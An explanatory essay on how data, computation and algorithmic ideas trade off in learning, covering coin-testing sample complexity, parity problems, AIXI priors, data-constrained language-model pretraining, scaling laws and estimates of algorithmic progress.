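Suppose Karl has a coin that is either fair or lands heads 51% of the time. He wants to know which, and accepts a 5% risk of calling a fair coin biased and a 5% risk of the opposite mistake. He tosses it n times and calls it biased if more than 50.5% of the tosses are heads. By chance, the share of heads varies with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n. For a 5% risk, the cutoff has to be 1.645 standard deviations away from both 50% and 51%, so

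n ≈ (1.645 × 0.5 / 0.005)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 27,000 tosses.

With only 1,000 tosses, Karl would be wrong about 38% of the time, and Ruth couldn't do any better. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024) explain in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* that the best possible test compares how probable the results are under each hypothesis. For a coin, this only requires counting heads, so more computation wouldn't help.

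The *sample complexity* of a problem is the smallest number of examples from which any method can reach a given accuracy, however much computation it uses. For a coin whose chance of heads differs from 50% by ε, it is on the order of 1/ε<sup>2</sup>, according to *Lecture 1* of a course on statistical learning (Tyagi and Mohan, 2019). Halving the difference therefore quadruples the tosses needed, so Karl would need about 108,000 to recognise a coin that lands heads 50.5% of the time.

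The same difference of one percentage point can be much easier to detect when the probabilities are close to zero. Karl needs only about 300 tosses to tell a coin that never lands heads from one that lands heads 1% of the time, because a single head rules out the first coin. Prior knowledge can also replace tosses. If he knows that only one coin in a hundred is biased, he can call every coin fair without tossing any and be wrong 1% of the time.

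Some questions can't be answered with any amount of the available kind of data. Suppose a machine repeatedly tosses two coins and reports only whether they match. Two coins that each land heads 80% of the time match in 68% of tosses, and so do two coins that each land heads 20% of the time. Even with a billion reports, no one could tell which pair is in the machine. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it. The coins' chance of landing heads isn't identifiable here, so finding it takes a different kind of observation, such as seeing how one of the coins lands.

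### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Even informative data aren't enough on their own to make predictions. Suppose a rule gives a yes or no answer in each of eight cases, and a learner has seen the answers to six. Four rules fit those answers, one for each way of answering the other two cases. If all rules are equally likely, any prediction about the seventh case has a 50% chance of being right.

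The *no-free-lunch theorems* generalise this. David Wolpert published one for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready published another for optimisation in 1997. Averaged over all possible rules, every learner does equally well on cases it hasn't seen, including a learner that always predicts the opposite of the pattern so far. Averaged over all possible problems, every search method that never checks the same candidate twice finds equally good answers in the same number of checks.

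The no-free-lunch theorems show that all learning methods do equally well on average when every possible rule gets the same weight. They don't prove that no method is better than any other in our world, or that general intelligence is impossible, as people sometimes claim. If a rule gives a yes-or-no answer for each 20-bit input, writing out all its answers takes 1,048,576 bits. Fewer than one in 2<sup>48,000</sup> of these rules has a description of under a million bits, so nearly all of them have no pattern that would shorten their description by even 5%. Nobody could learn anything from experience in a world governed by such rules. A learner that expects patterns loses some accuracy in patternless worlds but gains accuracy in the kind of world we seem to live in.

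The theorems do show that every successful learner relies on an assumption. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) defines *inductive bias* as anything, other than the data, that influences a learner's conclusion. A robot that learns to move its joints by trial and error relies mostly on data, while a gazelle that runs shortly after birth relies mostly on inductive bias.

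Griffiths, who studies human and machine learning at Princeton, points out that people have less than a million hours of experience to learn from. At 150 words a minute, that is at most nine billion words, while the language model GPT-3 had over 400 billion tokens to learn from in 2020. Builders of such systems often find it easier to get more data than to design a better bias, or starting assumption. People can't get more data, so they need biases that point towards the right answers. He suggests that evolution may have supplied these biases, in effect by training on a much larger data set beforehand. If so, part of the human advantage also comes from data.

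### How data, computation and method replace one another

One artificial problem shows all of these exchanges. A rule takes 1,000 bits and outputs the *parity* of ten of them, which is 1 if an odd number of the ten are 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner knows the rule has this form, but doesn't know which ten bits it uses. It sees random strings of 1,000 bits, each labeled with the correct output.

There are about 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup>, or 2<sup>78</sup>, possible sets of ten bits. A wrong set matches each label by chance half the time, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong sets. About 80 examples, plus a margin for bad luck, are therefore enough to determine the answer. After 60 examples, about 230,000 sets still fit, and no amount of computation can identify the right one. After 100 examples, the chance that any wrong set still fits is less than one in a million.

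But the learner still has to find the set that fits. Checking all of them at a billion a second would take about eight million years.

With somewhat more than 1,000 examples, the learner can work out much faster which bits count by treating each example as an equation. The equations have one unknown for each of the 1,000 bits, which is 1 if that bit counts and 0 if it doesn't. If a string has 1s in places 3, 8 and 20 and its label is 1, then unknowns 3, 8 and 20 add up to an odd number. Adding two equations cancels every unknown they share, since only odd or even matters. The learner uses one equation to remove one unknown from all the other equations, and repeats this with other equations and unknowns until each equation has a single unknown left. This is *Gaussian elimination*, and it takes about 1,000<sup>3</sup>, or a billion, steps.

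With only 100 examples, Ruth could also look for a better method. The ten bits can be split into two groups of five, and there are only 8.3 × 10<sup>12</sup> possible groups of five. For each group, Ruth works out its parity on all 100 examples and stores the results as a string of 100 digits. The strings of the two correct groups add up to the 100 labels, digit by digit, modulo 2. So for any group, she can work out which string its partner would need and look it up.

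| Examples | Method | Work | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Any | None is enough | Never |
| 100 | Try every set of ten | 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> steps | 8 million years |
| 100 | Match groups of five | 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> steps and over 100 terabytes of memory | 5 hours |
| 1,010 | Gaussian elimination | 10<sup>9</sup> steps | 1 second |

Ten times as much data saves eight million years of computation, and one good idea with a lot of memory saves nearly as much. None of these helps when there are only 60 examples.

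Gaussian elimination doesn't use the fact that only ten bits count. A learner that didn't know this would have to choose among 2<sup>1,000</sup> sets, and would need about 1,000 examples whatever its method. Knowing that only ten bits count therefore replaces about 900 examples. In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy makes the general point that more complex concepts take more data points to learn. If 20 bits counted instead of ten, the minimum number of examples would rise from 78 to 138.

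### Gaps between enough data and a feasible computation

If one label in ten is wrong, at random, each example provides about 0.53 bits instead of one, so the learner needs roughly 150 examples, plus a margin. With 300 examples, the correct set matches about 270 labels, while every wrong set almost certainly matches fewer than 240. Trying every set still works, and the noise only about doubles the data needed.

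Gaussian elimination fails, though. It adds equations together, and a sum that includes an odd number of wrong labels is wrong. A sum of 20 examples is right only 50.6% of the time, and a sum of several hundred is no better than a coin toss. The learner can't leave out the wrong labels because it can't identify them. The chance that 1,000 random examples all have correct labels is about one in 6 × 10<sup>45</sup>.

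Researchers call this a *statistical-computational gap*, meaning that the data are enough to determine the answer but nobody knows a fast way to find it. For noisy parities of k bits out of n, the computer scientist Gregory Valiant published a method in 2012 that takes about n<sup>0.8k</sup> steps. This is much faster than trying every set, but still far too slow for ten bits out of 1,000.

Another example is finding a hidden group of friends among a million people. Any two people know each other with probability one half, except that the members of the hidden group all know each other. If the group has more than about 40 members, an exhaustive search can recognise it, because groups that large don't arise by chance. The known fast methods need a group of around 1,000.

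It is very hard to prove that such a gap is real, because a proof would usually also show that P isn't equal to NP. Researchers instead show that whole families of methods fail, but this evidence is limited, as parity illustrates. Methods that use only averages over many examples can't learn parities quickly, even without noise. A set with nine of the ten correct bits matches the labels no more often than a random set does, so these methods can't detect when they are getting closer, just as Karl can't tell how close a wrong code is. Yet Gaussian elimination solves the noise-free problem in a second, because it uses exact equations instead of averages. An apparent gap may therefore only mean that nobody has had the right idea yet.

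Neural networks normally learn from averages, by repeatedly adjusting their connection strengths, or weights, to reduce the average error. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained many kinds of network on small noise-free parity problems. The networks learned them, but the number of training steps grew roughly as n raised to a power that increased with k, close to the limit for methods based on averages. Accuracy stayed at chance level for a long time and then jumped. The paper showed that the weights for the correct bits had been growing all along, too slowly to affect the accuracy, so the networks weren't just guessing until they got lucky.

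Edelman and colleagues followed this up in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023), using fixed sets of examples. Training succeeded with enough of some combination of network size, data, training steps and luck. Wider networks learned from fewer examples, because a network with more units is more likely to have a few that happen to start close to the solution. The extra width works as a parallel search, so here computation replaces data.

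Extra information about the steps helps far more. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves that a small language-model-like network can learn the whole rule in a single training update if its labels also include the parities of smaller groups, first pairs and then larger groups. These intermediate labels work like the clicks in Ruth's lock, but somebody who already knows the answer has to provide them.

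### Unlimited computation with a bad prior

So far the learner's starting assumption has been correct. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, has unlimited computation, so it shows how much computation can do when that assumption is wrong. AIXI considers every program that could be generating its observations and rewards, and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 1/2<sup>ℓ</sup>. It drops the programs that contradict what it has seen, then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward over the rest, assuming that it will keep choosing in the same way.

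The weights are AIXI's *prior*, its beliefs before it has seen any data. Like the weights in Legg and Hutter's measure, they depend on the programming language, or universal machine. This matters little for a learner that only watches and predicts, because although it may need a lot of data to overcome a bad prior, it only has to do so once. Suppose its prior gives only a one in 2<sup>50</sup> chance that Karl's coin has a 51% bias. If the coin is biased, each toss provides on average about 0.0003 bits of evidence for this, so after about 173,000 tosses the learner considers the coin as likely to be biased as fair.

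An agent also decides what data it gets. Suppose AIXI has two buttons. The left one gives half a point per turn. The right one would give a full point, but AIXI's prior assigns a 99% chance that pressing it ends all rewards forever. The expected reward per turn is 0.5 for the left button and 0.01 for the right, so AIXI presses left. Both hypotheses predict the same result for the left button, so pressing it never changes the 99% estimate, and AIXI keeps pressing the worse button forever even though it calculates perfectly.

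Leike and Hutter (2015) proved a general version of this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. For any computable policy, however foolish, they construct a universal machine that makes AIXI follow that policy as long as the policy's expected reward stays above some minimum. Under the machine's prior, any departure from the policy looks disastrous, so AIXI never tests whether that is true. Kosoy points out that for some universal machines AIXI always takes the same action for this reason. Such an agent can score close to the minimum on Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure if the measure's weights come from a more ordinary machine.

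Leike and Hutter also examined a weaker standard, *Pareto optimality*. A policy meets it if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. They showed that every policy meets this standard, including AIXI with any of these priors.

The theorem refutes the idea that any universal prior will work if the agent can compute enough. One can object that these machines are contrived, since somebody has to build the imaginary disaster into the language, and the theorem doesn't show that an ordinary programming language would produce such a bad prior. But no one has found an agreed definition of a natural universal machine.

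Making the agent try every action now and then would correct its false belief about the right button. But in a world where the right button really does end all rewards, trying it would leave the agent with none from then on. If a permanent trap lies behind the left button in one possible world and behind the right button in another, no agent can do well in both without knowing something in advance. Exploration therefore depends on the further assumption that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

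### How much can a clever mind infer from very little data?

In his story *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky argues the opposite, that people greatly underestimate how much a few observations reveal. In the story, a civilisation of people much cleverer than us sees the stars flash in a pattern. The flashes turn out to be frames of a picture from outside their universe, which is a simulation. The people spend the years between frames studying each one, deduce the physics of the outside world, and eventually outwit the beings who run the simulation. Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence watching a webcam would have thought of general relativity, though perhaps not as its preferred theory, by the third frame of a falling apple.

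The argument is that each bit of data can at best eliminate half of the remaining hypotheses, and a picture contains millions of bits. The parity problem shows that a little data can eliminate a huge number of hypotheses, since 100 one-bit labels are enough to identify one rule out of 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup>.

However, that learner starts with a list of rules that includes the right one, and each example eliminates about half of the wrong ones. The pixels in a video of a falling apple don't narrow down theories of gravity in this way. At 30 frames a second, the apple falls about two centimetres by the third frame. Near the Earth's surface, relativity changes Newton's predictions by less than one part in a billion, so over that distance the two theories differ by less than the width of an atom. No webcam can detect such a small difference, so the simpler theory would still rank higher.

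Yudkowsky claims only that the superintelligence would consider relativity. With enough computation, an agent can do that without special insight by listing every short program, but it needs data to know which one to believe. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a physicist who writes as titotal concluded that it couldn't deduce relativity from the frames, because they fit too many simpler theories.

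The history of relativity partly supports Yudkowsky. Einstein developed the theory with few observations to guide him. In 1915 he checked it against a single number, the 43 or so seconds of arc per century by which Mercury's orbit turns faster than Newton's theory predicts. Le Verrier discovered this discrepancy in 1859, after astronomers had spent generations recording Mercury's position. Einstein needed very little data, but it had to be the right data, and he couldn't have calculated it.

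Chaos sets a further limit, because small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) gives the example of a ball bouncing between round pins, where the error in its position grows about fivefold with each bounce. An error the width of an atom grows to more than two centimetres after twelve bounces. Predicting one more bounce requires measuring the starting position about five times as precisely, and better reasoning can't supply the missing precision. But an agent doesn't always need to predict so far ahead. A good pinball player watches the ball and corrects its path with the flippers, and a cleverer agent may choose plans in which small errors don't grow.

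Experiments can provide the missing information and reduce the computation needed. Suppose the parity learner may choose its own strings and ask for their labels. It first finds a string with the label 1, which means an odd number of the relevant bits are on. It switches off half of the bits that are on and asks again. If the label is still 1, the half left on contains an odd number of relevant bits. Otherwise, the half it switched off does. The learner repeats this with the half that contains the odd number, and after about nine questions it has found one relevant bit. It then keeps that bit off and looks for the next.

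A learner that can experiment finds all ten bits with roughly 120 questions and hardly any calculation. If one answer in ten is wrong and the errors are independent, it can ask each question 15 times and take the majority answer. That takes about 1,800 questions, with less than a 1% chance of any mistake. Experimenting makes the problem easy, even though nobody knows a fast way to solve it from random examples.

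So cleverness still helps when experiments are needed, because a clever agent can choose more informative ones. But it still has to wait for the results, and in *That Alien Message*, the humans would have had to put their questions to the aliens.

### Training language models when text is scarce

Training language models is a practical way to measure how far computation can replace data. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, start from the estimate that each year web text grows by about 3% while the computation used for training grows fourfold. They limited the training data to 200 million tokens and asked how good a model could become with unlimited computation.

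The obvious approach is to train on the same text repeatedly. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that up to four passes are nearly as good as new text, and that the gains then fall off quickly. Eventually more passes make the model worse through *overfitting*, in which it learns accidents of its training text that don't carry over to other text. Yang, Miao and Bordelon's *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) found that models trained on 10 to 100 million tokens did best after 9 to 14 passes, and that larger models reached that point sooner. Kim and Kotha's group also found that a model with 1.4 billion adjustable numbers, or *parameters*, did worse than one with 600 million.

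Kim and colleagues then changed the method in two ways. They increased *weight decay*, which discourages overfitting by shrinking the model's weights a little at every training step. The best setting for their largest models was more than 30 times the usual one. They also used *ensembling*, training several models separately and averaging their predictions.

They measured success by the *loss*, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. A loss of 3.75 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 43 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.17 corresponds to 24. They used the trend in their results to estimate the loss each recipe would reach with unlimited computation.

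| Recipe | Estimated lowest loss | Data the standard recipe would need for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| More weight decay, ever larger models | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
| Also ensembles of ever more models | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

The 5.17 figure comes from two extrapolations, first to infinitely many models and then to infinitely large ones, based on only four model sizes. The best ensemble actually trained, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much data. That is still a large gain from computation, but it required a better method, because extra computation under the standard recipe either didn't help or made results worse.

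Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) show this especially clearly in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*. With 100 million tokens, an earlier recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at about 10<sup>19</sup> arithmetic operations, and the loss rose with more computation. A sensible user would stop there, so the budget curve would flatten instead of falling. Better settings and ensembling lowered the loss to 3.27 with the same computation and to just under 3.20 with ten times as much. Better settings alone only delayed the rise in loss, while with ensembling the loss kept falling over the whole range they tried.

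The gains shrink with more training, however. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) based *q0* on Solomonoff's idea of averaging over many possible explanations of the data. They save many versions of a model during training, use each version to help teach the next, and combine their predictions. With 56 passes over 100 million tokens, this matched an ordinary ensemble that used 256 passes. Its loss was 3.003 with 256 passes and 2.987 with 960, so nearly four times the training lowered the loss by only 0.016. Mandal and colleagues put the final result at 12.9 times the data efficiency of their reference model, but the ordinary ensemble had already reached about ten times, so the figure isn't comparable with the 5.17 above.

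Yang, Miao and Bordelon's theory explains why ensembling helps and why it levels off. In their simplified model of learning, the error of an ensemble of E models is

error = shared part + (error of one model − shared part) / E.

Averaging several models removes the errors that differ from model to model, but not the errors they share because they learned from the same examples. If a single model has an error of 1 and the shared part is 0.6, averaging four models gives an error of 0.7 and averaging a hundred gives 0.604. The shared error falls only as the number of examples grows, in proportion to a negative power of that number that depends on the task. Yang and colleagues also tested real language models and found that four models together beat a single model twice as wide that used the same computation.

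Other methods change the learner's assumptions. *Diffusion* language models learn to restore text with parts missing, whereas ordinary models always predict the next token. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that diffusion models do better than ordinary ones on repeated data but need much more computation. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) traces most of the benefit to randomly hiding tokens, and finds that ordinary models can match it with similar random disturbances during training. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found that hiding parts of the input improved ordinary models that already had strong weight decay. Training on sentences with words missing probably teaches a model something more general than the exact sentences.

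A model can also write new training text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) generated 32 new versions of each document in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*. Joining versions of the same document into one long text raised data efficiency from 1.48 to 1.80 times. If the model writing the new versions was trained on other text, some of the gain comes from that text rather than from computation.

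None of these results overcomes the limit that applies to Karl's coin. Ordinary training leaves a lot of the information in a text unused, and better methods with more computation extract some of it. Similarly, a learner can use more computation to solve a parity problem from 100 examples when Gaussian elimination would need 1,000. Nobody knows how much usable information remains. The experiments are small: Kim and Kotha's first study used at most 1.6 billion tokens for training from scratch. They extrapolate that the roughly fivefold saving would persist with more text, but no one has tested this at the size of the largest models.

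## Does training turn resources into intelligence?

A developer who trains a model uses resources, such as computation and text, to produce a better method. To anyone who uses the trained model, its skill looks like intelligence. This makes it harder to divide ability into resources and intelligence.

Suppose Karl opens a thousand locks like Ruth's by trying every code. At an average of 10,000 seconds each, this takes him about 116 days. Along the way he learns to feel how the dials jam, and from then on he opens every lock within 80 seconds. After about another thousand locks, he has saved as much time as he spent practising. If Karl were a program, he could also copy his new skill to any number of machines with almost no effort.

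Whether those 116 days count as resources or as intelligence depends on when we start counting. Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence avoids this choice by assigning separate weights to the computation that produces a policy and the computation that runs it. But if intelligence is the quality of a method, there is no paradox, because Karl used resources to become more intelligent.

Writing down the thousand codes wouldn't have made him cleverer. To find out whether training has produced a method or just a store of answers, one has to test the model on problems that weren't in its training data.

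### Evolution

Evolution turned resources into intelligence on the largest scale we know of. In the interview with Petillo, Kosoy calls it "a very primitive brute force algorithm" that eventually created a much more sophisticated one, the human brain. Evolution keeps the changes that work, so it isn't brute force in the way Karl's dialling is. Kosoy concludes that with enough trial and error, people could produce highly capable agents long before they understand them.

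*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) estimates how much computation it would take to repeat evolution. It counts only the period since nervous systems appeared, because engineers can run computers on electricity and don't have to reinvent metabolism. There are about 10<sup>19</sup> insects. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10<sup>5</sup>, that makes 10<sup>24</sup> neurons, and multiplying by ten to cover all other animals gives 10<sup>25</sup>. To get through a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to simulate these neurons a billion times faster than real time. Simulating each neuron takes between about one and 10<sup>10</sup> operations per simulated second, depending on the level of detail.

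Shulman and Bostrom estimate the total at 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second, though the figures they list give about 10<sup>34</sup> for the lower end. The best supercomputer of the time performed 10<sup>16</sup>. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times as fast every 6.7 years, and at that rate the best supercomputer would reach only about 10<sup>31</sup> after a century.

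An engineer could probably produce intelligence with much less computation than evolution would take. Much of evolution was not selection for intelligence but for other things, such as parasites and immune systems overcoming each other's defenses. Mutations that have always been lethal also keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and they have no good way to tell which. Cutting 25 orders of magnitude from the lower estimate would leave 10<sup>9</sup> operations per second, which a phone can do. Cutting 5 from the upper estimate would leave 10<sup>39</sup>, far beyond any computer anyone knows how to build.

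The estimate also assumes that repeating evolution on one Earth would be enough to produce intelligence. If intelligence evolves on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life, repeating its evolution reliably could take 10<sup>1000</sup> times the resources. Our existence may be very weak evidence of how hard it was, because anyone who asks must live on a planet where it happened.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. On one view, we should favour hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. This makes easy evolution 10<sup>1000</sup> times more likely compared with hard evolution, which is a very strong conclusion to draw from almost no evidence. On another view, we should reason as if we were a random sample of the observers who do exist. All of them will find that intelligence evolved on their planet, so to tell whether evolution is easy or hard, we need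 evidence that we weren't bound to see.

Octopuses provide some evidence that intelligence isn't very hard to evolve. Their last common ancestor with humans was a worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet they evolved memory and tool use separately. Crows and elephants are also impressively intelligent. These examples rule out some ways in which intelligence could be hard to evolve, but not all of them. The worm already had a nervous system, which may have been the step that required luck, and no animal has separately evolved human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolution should still make us somewhat more confident that people can build human-level AI. But we can't infer from this how many resources building it would take.

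### Scaling laws

Training a neural network needs far less trial and error than evolution, because the learning algorithm calculates which way to adjust each weight instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. Researchers can also measure what they get for the computation. A *scaling law* is a formula that predicts a model's loss from the resources used to train it. In its simplest form,

loss = k × C<sup>−α</sup>,

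where C is the training computation and k and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, discusses a well-known case in which α is 0.05. Doubling the computation then multiplies the loss by 2<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.966, a fall of 3.4%. For a model that starts with a loss of 3, the formula gives these results:

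| Training computation | Loss | Equally likely next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 20 |
| 2 | 2.90 | 18 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 14 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 11 |
| 1 million | 1.50 | 4.5 |

According to the formula, halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation. The formula can't be right at all scales, though, because nobody can predict text perfectly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) assume that 1.9 of the loss is unavoidable, and in their experiments the rest falls as computation grows, with an exponent of 0.093. If the loss is 3, better training can then reduce only 1.1 of it. Doubling the computation cuts that 1.1 by 6.2%, for a total loss of 2.93. With a million times the computation, the total is 2.20, not the 1.50 that the formula predicts.

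So more computation lowers loss predictably, but each equal reduction takes more computation than the last. The formula holds only if the developer also increases model size and the amount of text, so it doesn't apply when text is scarce.

### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that can use more computation have been by far the most effective in AI. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers tried to build human knowledge of the subject into their programs. This helped at first, but progress eventually stalled. As computation became cheaper, programs that relied on search and learning overtook them.

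The budget curves cross in these cases because built-in knowledge gives a program an early lead, but a general method keeps improving after that program has levelled off. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* mentions a possible example from language models. Removing low-quality text from the training data helps when there is little computation, but according to the paper *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, removing nothing is best when there is enough.

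One reply to Sutton is that a method that can use more computation is itself an idea, and often a hard one to find. A table of stored answers doesn't become intelligent on a faster machine. When text was scarce, more computation even made language models worse until researchers found better ways to train them. Sutton's history is good evidence about which ideas to look for, but it doesn't show that computation is enough without them. It also covers decades in which the price of computation fell, so someone with a fixed budget and a deadline next month may still do better with built-in knowledge.

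### Computation as a unit of intelligence

If developers stick to one good recipe, the amount of computation is enough to rank their models. One proposal is therefore to treat the *FLOP*, a single arithmetic operation, as a local unit of intelligence, just as the local currency can measure wealth within one country at one time. The proposal includes a similar claim about neurons, that among closely related species, those with bigger brains tend to be more intelligent.

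Critics of the comparison with brains point out that Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours, and that Einstein's was smaller than average. The claim about FLOPs is easier to defend, but only because it keeps the method fixed. With one method, computation shows how far a model has moved along a single budget curve. We can't use it to compare models trained with different methods, just as we can't tell whether someone with dollars is richer than someone with yen without an exchange rate.

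A more ambitious proposal, from 2026, converts *effective compute*, which is the actual computation multiplied by the algorithm's efficiency, into IQ points. When effective compute grows about tenfold, a model's success on a typical test rises from 10% to 90%. For people, the same rise on a typical IQ question spans about 50 IQ points. If the two ranges match, each tenfold increase in effective compute is worth about 50 points, so intelligence grows with the logarithm of effective compute. The proposal gives a range of 25 to 100 points per tenfold increase. It also holds that intelligence grows with the logarithm of the amount of training data, and that compute and data have to grow together.

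If each tenfold increase in effective compute added 50 IQ points, going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 10<sup>18</sup> times as much effective compute. According to the proposal, some of the enormous IQs people imagine for future AI may be physically impossible.

Commenters objected that the range from 10% to 90% depends on who designs the tests, because designers mix easy and hard questions and don't publish tests that models already pass. The reply was that the curves are symmetrical only on a logarithmic scale, which is a reason to prefer that scale but doesn't show that 50 is the right number. Another commenter noted that small models trained to imitate large ones seem much closer to them in intelligence than the formula implies. Such a small model benefits from the computation that went into the large one, so its own computation is a poor guide to its skill.

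Other estimates are much lower. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that a tenfold increase adds about 15 IQ points, or one standard deviation of human performance, with wide error bars. It compares the exam results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which differ by perhaps 10 to 30 times in effective compute. TrackingAI, which gives AI models IQ tests, recorded a rise of 15–20 points a year between 2024 and 2026, when effective compute grew by very roughly ten times a year. Test scores may understate the growth, because models gain some abilities much earlier than others. Raising a model's IQ from 100 to 200 would take 100 times as much effective compute at 50 points per tenfold increase, and about five million times as much at 15.

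Effective compute is attractive because a new algorithm that needs a third as many operations as the old one, whatever the size of the model, is equivalent to three times the computation. Ability is then the product of intelligence and resources, as with method B′. Whether language models work this way depends on how their algorithms have improved.

### How much progress comes from better algorithms?

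*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that better algorithms reduced the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, or nearly threefold a year. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list more recent estimates, including one of 3.5 times a year for the whole process of building a model and another of 10 times a year. They warn that nobody outside AI companies knows exactly how much computation has gone into models since 2024.

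Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency came from. They removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed. Most changes saved less than half the computation. Together, all the changes they tested made a small model only 7.9 times as efficient as one from before 2017, although multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7. Even with generous allowances for improvements they couldn't test, the total gain stayed below 100-fold.

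They found most of the missing progress by comparing larger models. Before 2017, the standard language model was the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. A Transformer can look back directly at any earlier token. The table shows how many times as much computation an LSTM needs to match a Transformer.

| Point of comparison | Computation an LSTM needs, relative to a Transformer |
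|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3 | 7.9 times |
| Loss of 4.4 | 29 times |
| Amount of computation used in 2017 | 77 times |
| Amount of computation used in 2023 | 352 times |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and the last one uses an early form of the Transformer. An improvement like this is *scale-dependent*, because its value grows with the amount of computation. Another example is a change in how developers divide computation between model size and amount of text. Around 2020 they followed a rule that favoured larger models over more text, and in 2022 a better rule increased both equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that by 2023 the change was worth a factor of 3.7.

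By their account, algorithms became about 3,360 times as efficient by 2023, which is 11.7 doublings. The Transformer and the new rule provided 10.4 of those, or 88%. For someone training a small model with 10<sup>16</sup> operations, algorithms might have become only about 20 times as efficient, which is less than computers improved in the same period.

Making up for the lack of the better idea therefore takes a larger multiple of computation as models grow, as it did for methods A and B. So no single number describes how much better a Transformer is than an LSTM. The rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which algorithm is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger models that all use the same algorithm. The models' efficiency seems to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers.

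These results come from small experiments. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, so most of the 352 comes from extending a trend far beyond the data. Researchers have also put much more effort into tuning Transformers than LSTMs, and a well-tuned LSTM might do better. But Forethought thinks the study may understate the effect. The study assigned a constant factor of two to *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only part of the network for each token. Two later papers estimated the gain at 7 times and 20 times, and both found that it grows with computation.

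Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reached a similar conclusion from a review of published models and tests on a model with 165 million parameters. Three improvements that help at any size made the test model about 3.5 times as efficient, while he estimates the Transformer's gain at 10 to 50 times or more at large scale. One of his examples is multi-query attention, which saves memory. It did little for the small models of 2019, which had memory to spare, but became important as models grew.

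Josephson calls hardware and algorithms complements. Each does make the other more valuable, but better algorithms can still replace some hardware. DeepSeek-V3, a model from a Chinese company with limited access to the best chips, took 2.8 million chip-hours for its final training run. Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million chip-hours on more powerful chips. Better algorithms replaced at least nine tenths of the computation in this case, although Josephson notes that the most important ones work best at large scale.

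The difference matters for proposals to limit AI by limiting computation. Forethought discusses a draft international agreement that would cap training runs at 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Its drafters assume that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. After five years, a model at the cap would be as capable as one that takes 243 times as much computation today. If most past gains appeared only because models kept growing, the cap would hold back progress for much longer. But Forethought adds that the past may be a poor guide, since future computers may make ideas that are worthless today useful.

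### Can better research make up for scarce computation?

Better algorithms save computation, but developers also need a lot of computation to test ideas for them. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computation in 2024 for the final training of models it released, and most of the rest for experiments. If AI systems take over the research, there could soon be vastly more research labour, while chips remain scarce. How much this would speed up progress depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between labour and computation.

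Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates this with the constant-elasticity formula, in which σ depends on the exponent ρ. The inputs are now labour and computation, which have equal weight and both start at 1, and the output is the speed of progress. The table shows how the output changes if labour grows while computation stays at 1.

| ρ | σ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with a million times the labour | Highest possible speed |
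|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

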